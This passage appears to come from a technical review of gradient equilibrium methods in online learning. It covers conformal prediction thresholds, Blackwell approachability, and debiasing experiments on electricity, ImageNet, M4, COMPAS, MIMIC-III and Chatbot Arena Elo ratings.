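If the losses are convex, equilibrium does imply a different kind of optimality, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call "no move regret". No fixed shift applied to all the parameters would have lowered the average loss by more than a vanishing amount. The predictions −1, −1, 4.449 do not have this property, since lowering all three by 0.816 cuts the mean squared error from 2 to 1.33. For smooth losses, no move regret also implies equilibrium, but this can fail for the quantile loss because it has a kink. Suppose every score is 0.5 and the threshold in round t is 0.5 + 1/√t. The threshold is always above the score, so coverage is 100% instead of 90%. Yet the total regret after 10,000 rounds is at most 20, and no fixed shift would help in the long run, because any downward shift would eventually put the threshold below every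 score.

*Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* identifies a stronger notion, linearised regret, that does imply coverage. Linearised regret against a fixed threshold u is the sum of g_t(q_t − u), which replaces each loss with the straight line that touches it at the current threshold. In the example, a threshold of 0.4 has an actual loss of 0.09 per round, so ordinary regret against it is negative. The straight lines have no kink, so they keep falling as the threshold drops below 0.5. As a result, the linearised regret against 0.4 exceeds 100 after 10,000 rounds and grows in proportion to T.

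The general argument is similar. If the sum of the gradients is large and positive, the linearised regret is large against a very low u, and if the sum is large and negative, the regret is large against a very high u. A method that keeps linearised regret small enough against every u must therefore keep the sum of the gradients small. For the quantile loss, this means correct long-run coverage. Theorem 3.1 of the paper makes this argument precise for any online algorithm.

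The paper's own method, UP-OCP, needs no step size. It treats each round as a bet and tracks a notional wealth W, which starts at 1. Let λ_t be (the number of misses so far + 1/2)/t. The threshold is W(λ_t − α)/(α(1 − α)). A miss multiplies the wealth by λ_t/α, and a hit multiplies it by (1 − λ_t)/(1 − α). Repeated misses therefore raise the threshold exponentially, so the method can adapt to scores of any scale. For α = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, its bound on coverage error is about 1.7 percentage points if scores are at most 1, and 2.2 if they are at most 1,000. The threshold rule with η = 0.05 has a much tighter bound of 0.21 points in the first case, but its bound in the second is above 100% and therefore uninformative.

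The drawback is that UP-OCP occasionally produces useless sets. Whenever λ_t falls below α, the threshold is negative and the set is empty. With α = 0.1, the fifth threshold is always exactly 0 if the first four rounds are hits. For i.i.d. scores, the paper proves that the average of the thresholds converges to the right value, which is weaker than the 2024 result that the threshold itself converges.

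Decaying step sizes can achieve both gradient equilibrium and no regret. When steps are proportional to 1/√t and the losses are convex with bounded gradients, the standard bound on regret per round is of order 1/√T. If the parameter stays bounded, summation by parts, as in the 2024 proof, gives a bound of the same order on the average gradient. The standard regret bound assumes that the method keeps the parameter in a bounded set, which the threshold rule does automatically when scores are bounded.

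### Blackwell approachability

*Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (Lee, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2026) places gradient equilibrium within the older theory of repeated games. In 1956 David Blackwell studied a game in which a learner and an opponent each choose an action in every round, and their choices determine a payoff, which is a list of numbers. The learner wants the average payoff to approach a chosen target set, whatever the opponent does.

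In Blackwell's strategy, whenever the average payoff is outside the target, the learner finds a line (or a plane, in higher dimensions) that separates the average from the target, and plays an action that guarantees a next payoff on the target's side. The learner can make the average payoff approach a closed convex target if and only if such an action exists for every direction of the separating line.

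Gradient equilibrium is a case of this game in which the learner's action is the parameter, the opponent chooses the loss, the payoff is the negative gradient, and the target is the single point zero. Blackwell's requirement then becomes a necessary and sufficient condition for equilibrium, whereas the condition in the 2025 paper was only sufficient. For prediction sets, the requirement is that the user can force a hit and can force a miss. Both are possible when scores are bounded. If scores can be arbitrarily large in any round, no finite threshold forces a hit, and an opponent can make every round a miss.

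Lee and colleagues also do the reverse, using a gradient equilibrium method to play Blackwell's game. The learner treats the method's parameter as the direction and plays the action that Blackwell's condition supplies for that direction. The negative of the payoff is then used as the method's gradient. If the target is zero, this gradient never pushes the parameter outwards, so the problem is restorative, and the average payoff tends to zero along with the average gradient. For larger targets, the construction also adds a point of the target to each gradient, so the average payoff stays close to an average of these points. Some targets need an extra dimension first. The translations in both directions preserve the order of the error.

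Earlier research had linked approachability to regret minimisation and to calibration, so Lee and colleagues conclude that gradient equilibrium is equivalent to these as well. Equivalence here means that a method for one problem can serve as a component in a method for the other, after a translation that changes the parameters and the losses. This is consistent with the counterexamples, such as the predictions −1, −1, 4.449, which have zero regret and a large bias.

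The translation from regret to equilibrium keeps only the direction of the regret method's output and rescales it to a length that grows with time, such as t, so that it eventually exceeds the unknown distance h. With a single threshold, the only directions are up and down, so the thresholds are t or −t. Once t exceeds the largest score, every set contains all answers or none, as in the trivial method described earlier. A variant that does not fix the length recovers ordinary gradient descent, which is far more useful. The equivalence therefore concerns what methods can guarantee, and a user still has to check that the resulting predictions are informative.

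With one parameter, gradient equilibrium is also easier to achieve than low regret, because equilibrium is possible at rate 1/T but no method can guarantee regret per round below order 1/√T. This difference does not contradict the translation by Lee and colleagues, which turns a regret problem with d parameters into an equilibrium problem with d + 1.

One practical gain is that known regret guarantees carry over to gradient equilibrium. Lee and colleagues, for example, obtain a small average gradient over every stretch of rounds, with an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the stretch's length. This result adds most when there are several parameters, because for a single threshold the fixed-step identity already applies to any stretch. With scores between 0 and 1 and η = 0.05, that identity guarantees coverage within 4.2 percentage points of the target over any 500 consecutive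 rounds.

### What "calibrated" means here

Ding and colleagues call quantile forecasts calibrated if, over the whole sequence, the share of outcomes at or below each forecast matches its quantile level. The 2025 paper achieves this for single quantiles. Calibration of probabilities usually means something stricter. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days when a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain.

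Debiasing does not ensure calibration. Suppose a forecaster says 30% on half of all days and 70% on the other half, but it rains on 70% of the first group and 30% of the second. Forecasts and outcomes both average 50%, so the debiasing condition holds, even though it rains more often on the days with the lower forecast. Angelopoulos and colleagues leave open whether some gradient equilibrium condition could capture full probability calibration. The equivalence result gives a partial answer, since it implies that a gradient equilibrium method can be used to build a calibrated forecaster. Lee and colleagues do not work out the details, and they note that the known translation between approachability and calibration can be computationally inefficient.

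## Experiments on real and simulated data

### Electricity demand and shuffled images

In their 2024 paper, Angelopoulos and colleagues ran the threshold rule on one series that drifts and one that does not, targeting 90% coverage. They compared a fixed step of 0.05 with steps of t^(−0.6). Their benchmark, called the oracle, is a constant threshold chosen in hindsight to give 90% coverage over the whole series.

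The drifting series is Elec2, which contains 45,312 measurements of electricity demand in New South Wales, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The forecast is the average demand between 24 and 48 hours earlier, and the score is the absolute error. The experiment uses the even-numbered measurements as the series and the odd-numbered ones to estimate instantaneous coverage.

The stable series consists of 45,000 photographs from the ImageNet validation set in shuffled order, with another 5,000 held out. A pretrained image classifier, ResNet-152, gives each possible label a probability. The paper defines the score as one minus the largest of these probabilities, but this ignores the true label, so each set would contain either every label or none. The intended score is presumably the usual one, which is one minus the probability of the true label.

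Long-run coverage quickly settled near 90% for both step-size schedules and for the oracle, so it does not distinguish them. With decaying steps, the threshold moved much less than with the fixed step, and the estimated instantaneous coverage stayed close to 90% instead of continuing to oscillate.

The ImageNet result is a fair test of instantaneous coverage. The Elec2 result is harder to interpret, because each round has only one or two held-out neighbours, so any estimate of the coverage probability has to pool errors from other times. A threshold that rose correctly for a volatile week would look too high against the pooled errors. The steady curve therefore shows that the threshold barely moved, but doesn't establish that it was right at each moment.

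Over rolling windows of 1,000 rounds, coverage stayed closer to 90% with the fixed step than with decaying steps, where it fluctuated about as much as the oracle's. Angelopoulos and colleagues argue that the fixed step's apparent advantage comes from overcorrection. After a chance run of misses, it issues overly wide sets, and the extra hits pull the window's average back to 90%.

For ImageNet, this reply is right. If every set had exactly 90% coverage, misses would be independent, and coverage in a 1,000-round window would have a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points. With evenly spread scores, a fixed step of 0.05 would reduce that to about 0.13 points. Coverage can be that regular only if past misses change the coverage of later sets. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* establishes this trade-off in general.

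The reply is weaker for Elec2. A constant threshold is too low in volatile periods and too high in calm ones, so fluctuating no more than the oracle is a weak standard. Some of the fixed step's regularity may be real adaptation to drift. Average set widths would help distinguish the two explanations, but the paper does not report them.

### Many short series, and resets

Angelopoulos and colleagues also tested four methods on the first 3,000 series of M4, a varied collection of 100,000 time series. One, DtACI, is a later method by Gibbs and Candès that adapts its step size as it runs. Another uses a decaying step size but resets it when the data seem to have changed. The table gives averages over the 3,000 series, and its last two columns are relative to the variance of the scores.

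| Method | Coverage | Infinite sets | Variance of threshold | Squared error of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fixed step | 90.2% | 1.12% | 1.58 | 2.92 |
| decaying steps | 90.0% | 0.69% | 1.32 | 2.37 |
| decay with resets | 88.5% | 0.50% | 1.14 | 1.97 |
| DtACI | 89.5% | 3.66% | 4.11 | 5.44 |

Decaying steps gave nearly the same coverage as the fixed step, with 38% fewer infinite sets and a steadier threshold. This is better evidence for decay than the results on the two single series, because it covers many kinds of data and compares the methods at almost equal coverage.

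The case for resets is less clear because their coverage was 88.5% rather than 90%. Lower thresholds produce more misses and fewer infinite sets, so the table does not show whether resets would still look better at 90% coverage.

The reset rule treats 10 misses in a row or 30 hits in a row as a sign of change and restarts the step size at B̂/n^0.6, where n counts the rounds since the reset and B̂ is an estimate of the range of the scores. If coverage is exactly 90% and misses are independent, 10 misses in a row occur about once in 11 billion rounds, but 30 hits in a row occur about once in 226 rounds, so the rule resets often even when nothing has changed. Each reset also loosens the coverage bound in Theorem 2. These false alarms may explain the low coverage, but the experiment does not isolate the cause.

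In one simulation, the scores have a standard deviation of 1, and their mean jumps from 0 to 2, then 4, then 6, at intervals of 1,000 rounds. After each jump, the threshold has to rise by 2. With steps of t^(−0.6) and no resets, this takes at least 140 misses after the first jump and 271 after the third. The version with resets catches up faster, especially towards the end, but it first has to detect the jump from ten misses in a row. These can take dozens of rounds to appear, because only about 76% of rounds just after a jump are misses.

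### Set widths in a later comparison

*Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2025) proposes a threshold rule that also responds to the size of each error, and it uses both the fixed and the decaying rule as baselines. It combines five datasets with three forecasting methods: Prophet, which models trends and seasons; an autoregression on the last three values; and Theta, which separates long-term from short-term movements. Coverage was between 89.2% and 90.7% for both baselines throughout. Their average set widths differed more (fixed step first, decaying steps second):

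| Data | Prophet | Autoregression | Theta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon share price | 55.2 / 97.2 | 19.1 / 20.2 | 18.1 / 17.5 |
| Google share price | 57.6 / 77.2 | 33.8 / 46.5 | 31.5 / 55.3 |
| New South Wales electricity | 0.433 / 0.531 | 0.133 / 0.122 | 0.081 / 0.100 |
| Delhi temperature | 7.54 / 8.84 | 6.82 / 6.36 | 6.36 / 6.56 |
| Simulated changes | 8.49 / 8.30 | 8.39 / 8.26 | 8.73 / 8.57 |

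On real data, decaying steps gave a larger average set width in nine of twelve cases, but a larger median width in only six. For the Theta forecasts of electricity demand, the median width was smaller with decay (0.059 against 0.075) but the average was larger, so a minority of very wide sets must have raised the average.

Decaying steps did better in all three simulated cases, but the simulation only appears to test sudden change. The outcome is a weighted sum of four random inputs plus noise, and the weights change twice in 2,000 rounds. But all three sets of weights give the outcome the same normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 6, and the three forecasting methods use only past outcomes, so the data are i.i.d. for these methods. The best possible width is then about 8.06, and decaying steps came closer to it, as the theory predicts.

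These results are the main evidence against a general preference for decaying step sizes. However, the paper reports each baseline at its best learning rate for each dataset, so a user who has to choose the rate in advance could see a different ranking.

### Debiasing forecasts

The 2025 paper's debiasing experiments test whether a simple correction can remove a model's average error. Angelopoulos and colleagues compared learning rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05, which they describe as ad hoc, with a rate of 0, which leaves the forecasts unchanged.

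Their first dataset, HelpSteer2, contains language models' answers, which people rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, to predict these ratings and then corrected its predictions on about 1,000 further examples. The average bias moved towards zero, and it did so faster at higher rates. If the original bias were constant, the average bias after 1,000 rounds would be 2% of it at a rate of 0.05, 10% at 0.01 and 63% at 0.001. The rate of 0.001 is therefore too low for a dataset of this size.

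The average loss hardly depended on the learning rate. Mean squared error is the variance of the errors plus the square of the bias, so removing a modest bias makes the errors average to zero but barely lowers the mean squared error when the errors vary widely. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 and a bias of 0.3, a perfect correction only lowers the mean squared error from 1.09 to 1.

The second dataset comes from Broward County, Florida, and contains scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending. Angelopoulos and colleagues divided each score, a whole number from 1 to 10, by 10 and treated the result as a probability. The converted scores were too low on average, although high scores overstated the risk for African-American defendants compared with Caucasian and Hispanic ones. Some of this bias may come from the conversion.

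For yes-or-no outcomes, the method adds 2e^θ/(1 + e^θ) − 1 to the predicted probability. This correction lies between −1 and 1, so the sum can be below 0 or above 1. The long-run bias again went to zero with little change in loss. Decaying learning rates gave smoother predictions but removed the bias more slowly.

### Debiasing by group

An overall bias of zero can hide opposite biases in different groups. The groupwise method therefore keeps one correction per group and adds up those that apply. Let z_t be a list with a 1 for each group the person belongs to and a 0 for every other group. The update is

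θ_{t+1} = θ_t − ηz_t(f_t + z_t·θ_t − y_t),

where z_t·θ_t is the sum of the corrections for that person's groups.

Suppose a hospital predicts a stay of 5 days for a married white patient, and the current corrections are 0.4 days for white patients and −0.1 for married ones. The adjusted forecast is 5.3 days. If the patient stays 7.3 days and the step size η is 0.05, both corrections rise by 0.1, to 0.5 and 0. The other corrections stay the same.

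Angelopoulos and colleagues applied this method to MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. A model based on decision trees predicted each patient's length of stay at admission. The groups were three ethnicities (Black, white and Asian) and four marital statuses (single, married, widowed and divorced). With the corrections, the bias went to zero in every group while the average loss stayed about the same. The groups overlap because each patient belongs to both an ethnic and a marital group. The theory requires a penalty for overlapping groups, but the MIMIC experiment worked without one. On COMPAS, the method also removed the bias for each race and sex.

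Bias takes longer to remove in small groups, because the average bias in a group of n people is the change in the group's correction divided by ηn. If the correction has moved by one day and η = 0.05, the remaining average bias is 0.1 days in a group of 200 and 0.004 days in a group of 5,000.

Removing the bias for each ethnicity and each marital status does not necessarily remove it for their combinations. Suppose forecasts are one day too high for married white and single Black patients, and one day too low for single white and married Black patients. If the four combinations are equally common, the bias is zero for white, Black, married and single patients. To remove the bias for the combinations, a user has to add them as separate groups.

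Most of these results appear only as plots, without tables of final biases or measures of uncertainty. The only comparison is with the uncorrected model, so the experiments do not show whether gradient descent does better than, for example, subtracting the average of past errors.

### Late and missing outcomes

In all of these tests, the method receives each outcome before it makes the next prediction. A hospital learns a patient's length of stay only at discharge, after it has admitted others, and reoffending can take years to observe. Corrections would therefore be delayed in practice, and the experiments do not measure how much the delay would matter.

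*Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* studies the labelling of cells on microscope slides, where some outcomes never become known because checking them is expensive. An expert checks a random 10% of each batch, and the method updates the prediction sets from those cells alone. Because the sample is random, long-run coverage provably holds for the unchecked cells too. In tests on pancreas, lung and ovary tissue, the share of misses approached the 10% target, and up to 70% of cells needed no expert review. The method doesn't handle late outcomes, because the expert's labels have to arrive before the next batch.

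### Combining several learning rates

In the 2025 paper, Angelopoulos and colleagues also tested a way to avoid choosing a single learning rate. On the MIMIC data, they tracked a quantile of the length of stay with eight rates between 0.001 and 10. They combined the eight results into a weighted average and adjusted the weights after each outcome.

Individual trackers with higher learning rates reached the target coverage faster but had a higher quantile loss. The weighted average reached the target faster than many of them, with a loss close to the best tracker's. Varying a second learning rate, which controls the weights, from 0.001 to 1 made almost no difference. This makes the method attractive in practice, but there is no proof of its coverage.

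### Elo ratings for AI models

The last experiment applies gradient equilibrium to the rating system of Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard that became Arena, where users compare answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. It covers votes on five models from August 2024.

The Elo system, best known from chess, gives each player a rating. If models a and b have ratings θ_a and θ_b, the predicted probability that b wins is

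p = 1/(1 + e^(θ_a − θ_b)).

Let y be 1 if b wins the vote and 0 if a wins. After the vote, the update adds η(y − p) to b's rating and subtracts the same amount from a's. Suppose a is rated 0.5 and b is rated 0.1, so p is about 0.40. If b wins and η = 0.1, b rises to 0.16 and a falls to 0.44.

The logistic loss is −log p if b wins and −log(1 − p) if a wins. Its derivative is p − y in b's rating and y − p in a's, so the Elo update is exactly a step of online gradient descent on this loss with step size η.

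By the fixed-step identity, the total change in a model's rating is η times the difference between its actual and predicted wins. If a model's rating rises from 0 to 0.5 over 1,000 votes with η = 0.1, it has won five more votes than predicted, a bias of half a percentage point. If ratings grow more slowly than the number of votes, predicted win rates become unbiased for every model that keeps appearing in a fixed share of votes.

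Angelopoulos and colleagues observed this without modifying the update, but they proved it only for a version with a lasso penalty. They suggest that a finer analysis might cover the original update, and their own Lemma 17 is enough. It limits how strongly logistic losses can push the ratings outward, and here it implies that the inner product of the gradient and the ratings is never below −0.279. The squared length of the gradient is at most 2, so each vote adds at most 2η² + 0.558η to the squared length of the vector of ratings. After T votes, the ratings can have grown at most in proportion to √T, so Proposition 5 gives gradient equilibrium for any sequence of votes. Whether the ratings stay bounded remains unproved.

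In the same experiment, the highest of the learning rates 0.01, 0.1 and 1 removed bias fastest but had the highest loss. At that rate, one vote between two equally rated models moves the prediction for a rematch from 50% to 73%. A rate of 0.1 balanced speed and loss much better. A lasso penalty smoothed the predictions slightly but left a small bias. Decaying step sizes made the ratings much smoother and still removed the bias, though more slowly.

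Unbiased win rates do not guarantee good predictions for particular pairs. Suppose model A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A, and all three pairs meet equally often. Equal ratings predict 50% every time, which matches each model's overall win rate but is wrong for every pair.

The Elo ratings in this experiment also differ from the leaderboard scores, which come from a Bradley–Terry regression. The regression uses the same formula for p but fits the ratings to all the votes together, so the order of the votes does not matter. Elo ratings depend on that order and give more weight to recent votes. If the regression is unpenalised, each model's predicted total wins equal its actual total in the data used for the fit, whereas the Elo guarantee concerns predictions made before each vote.
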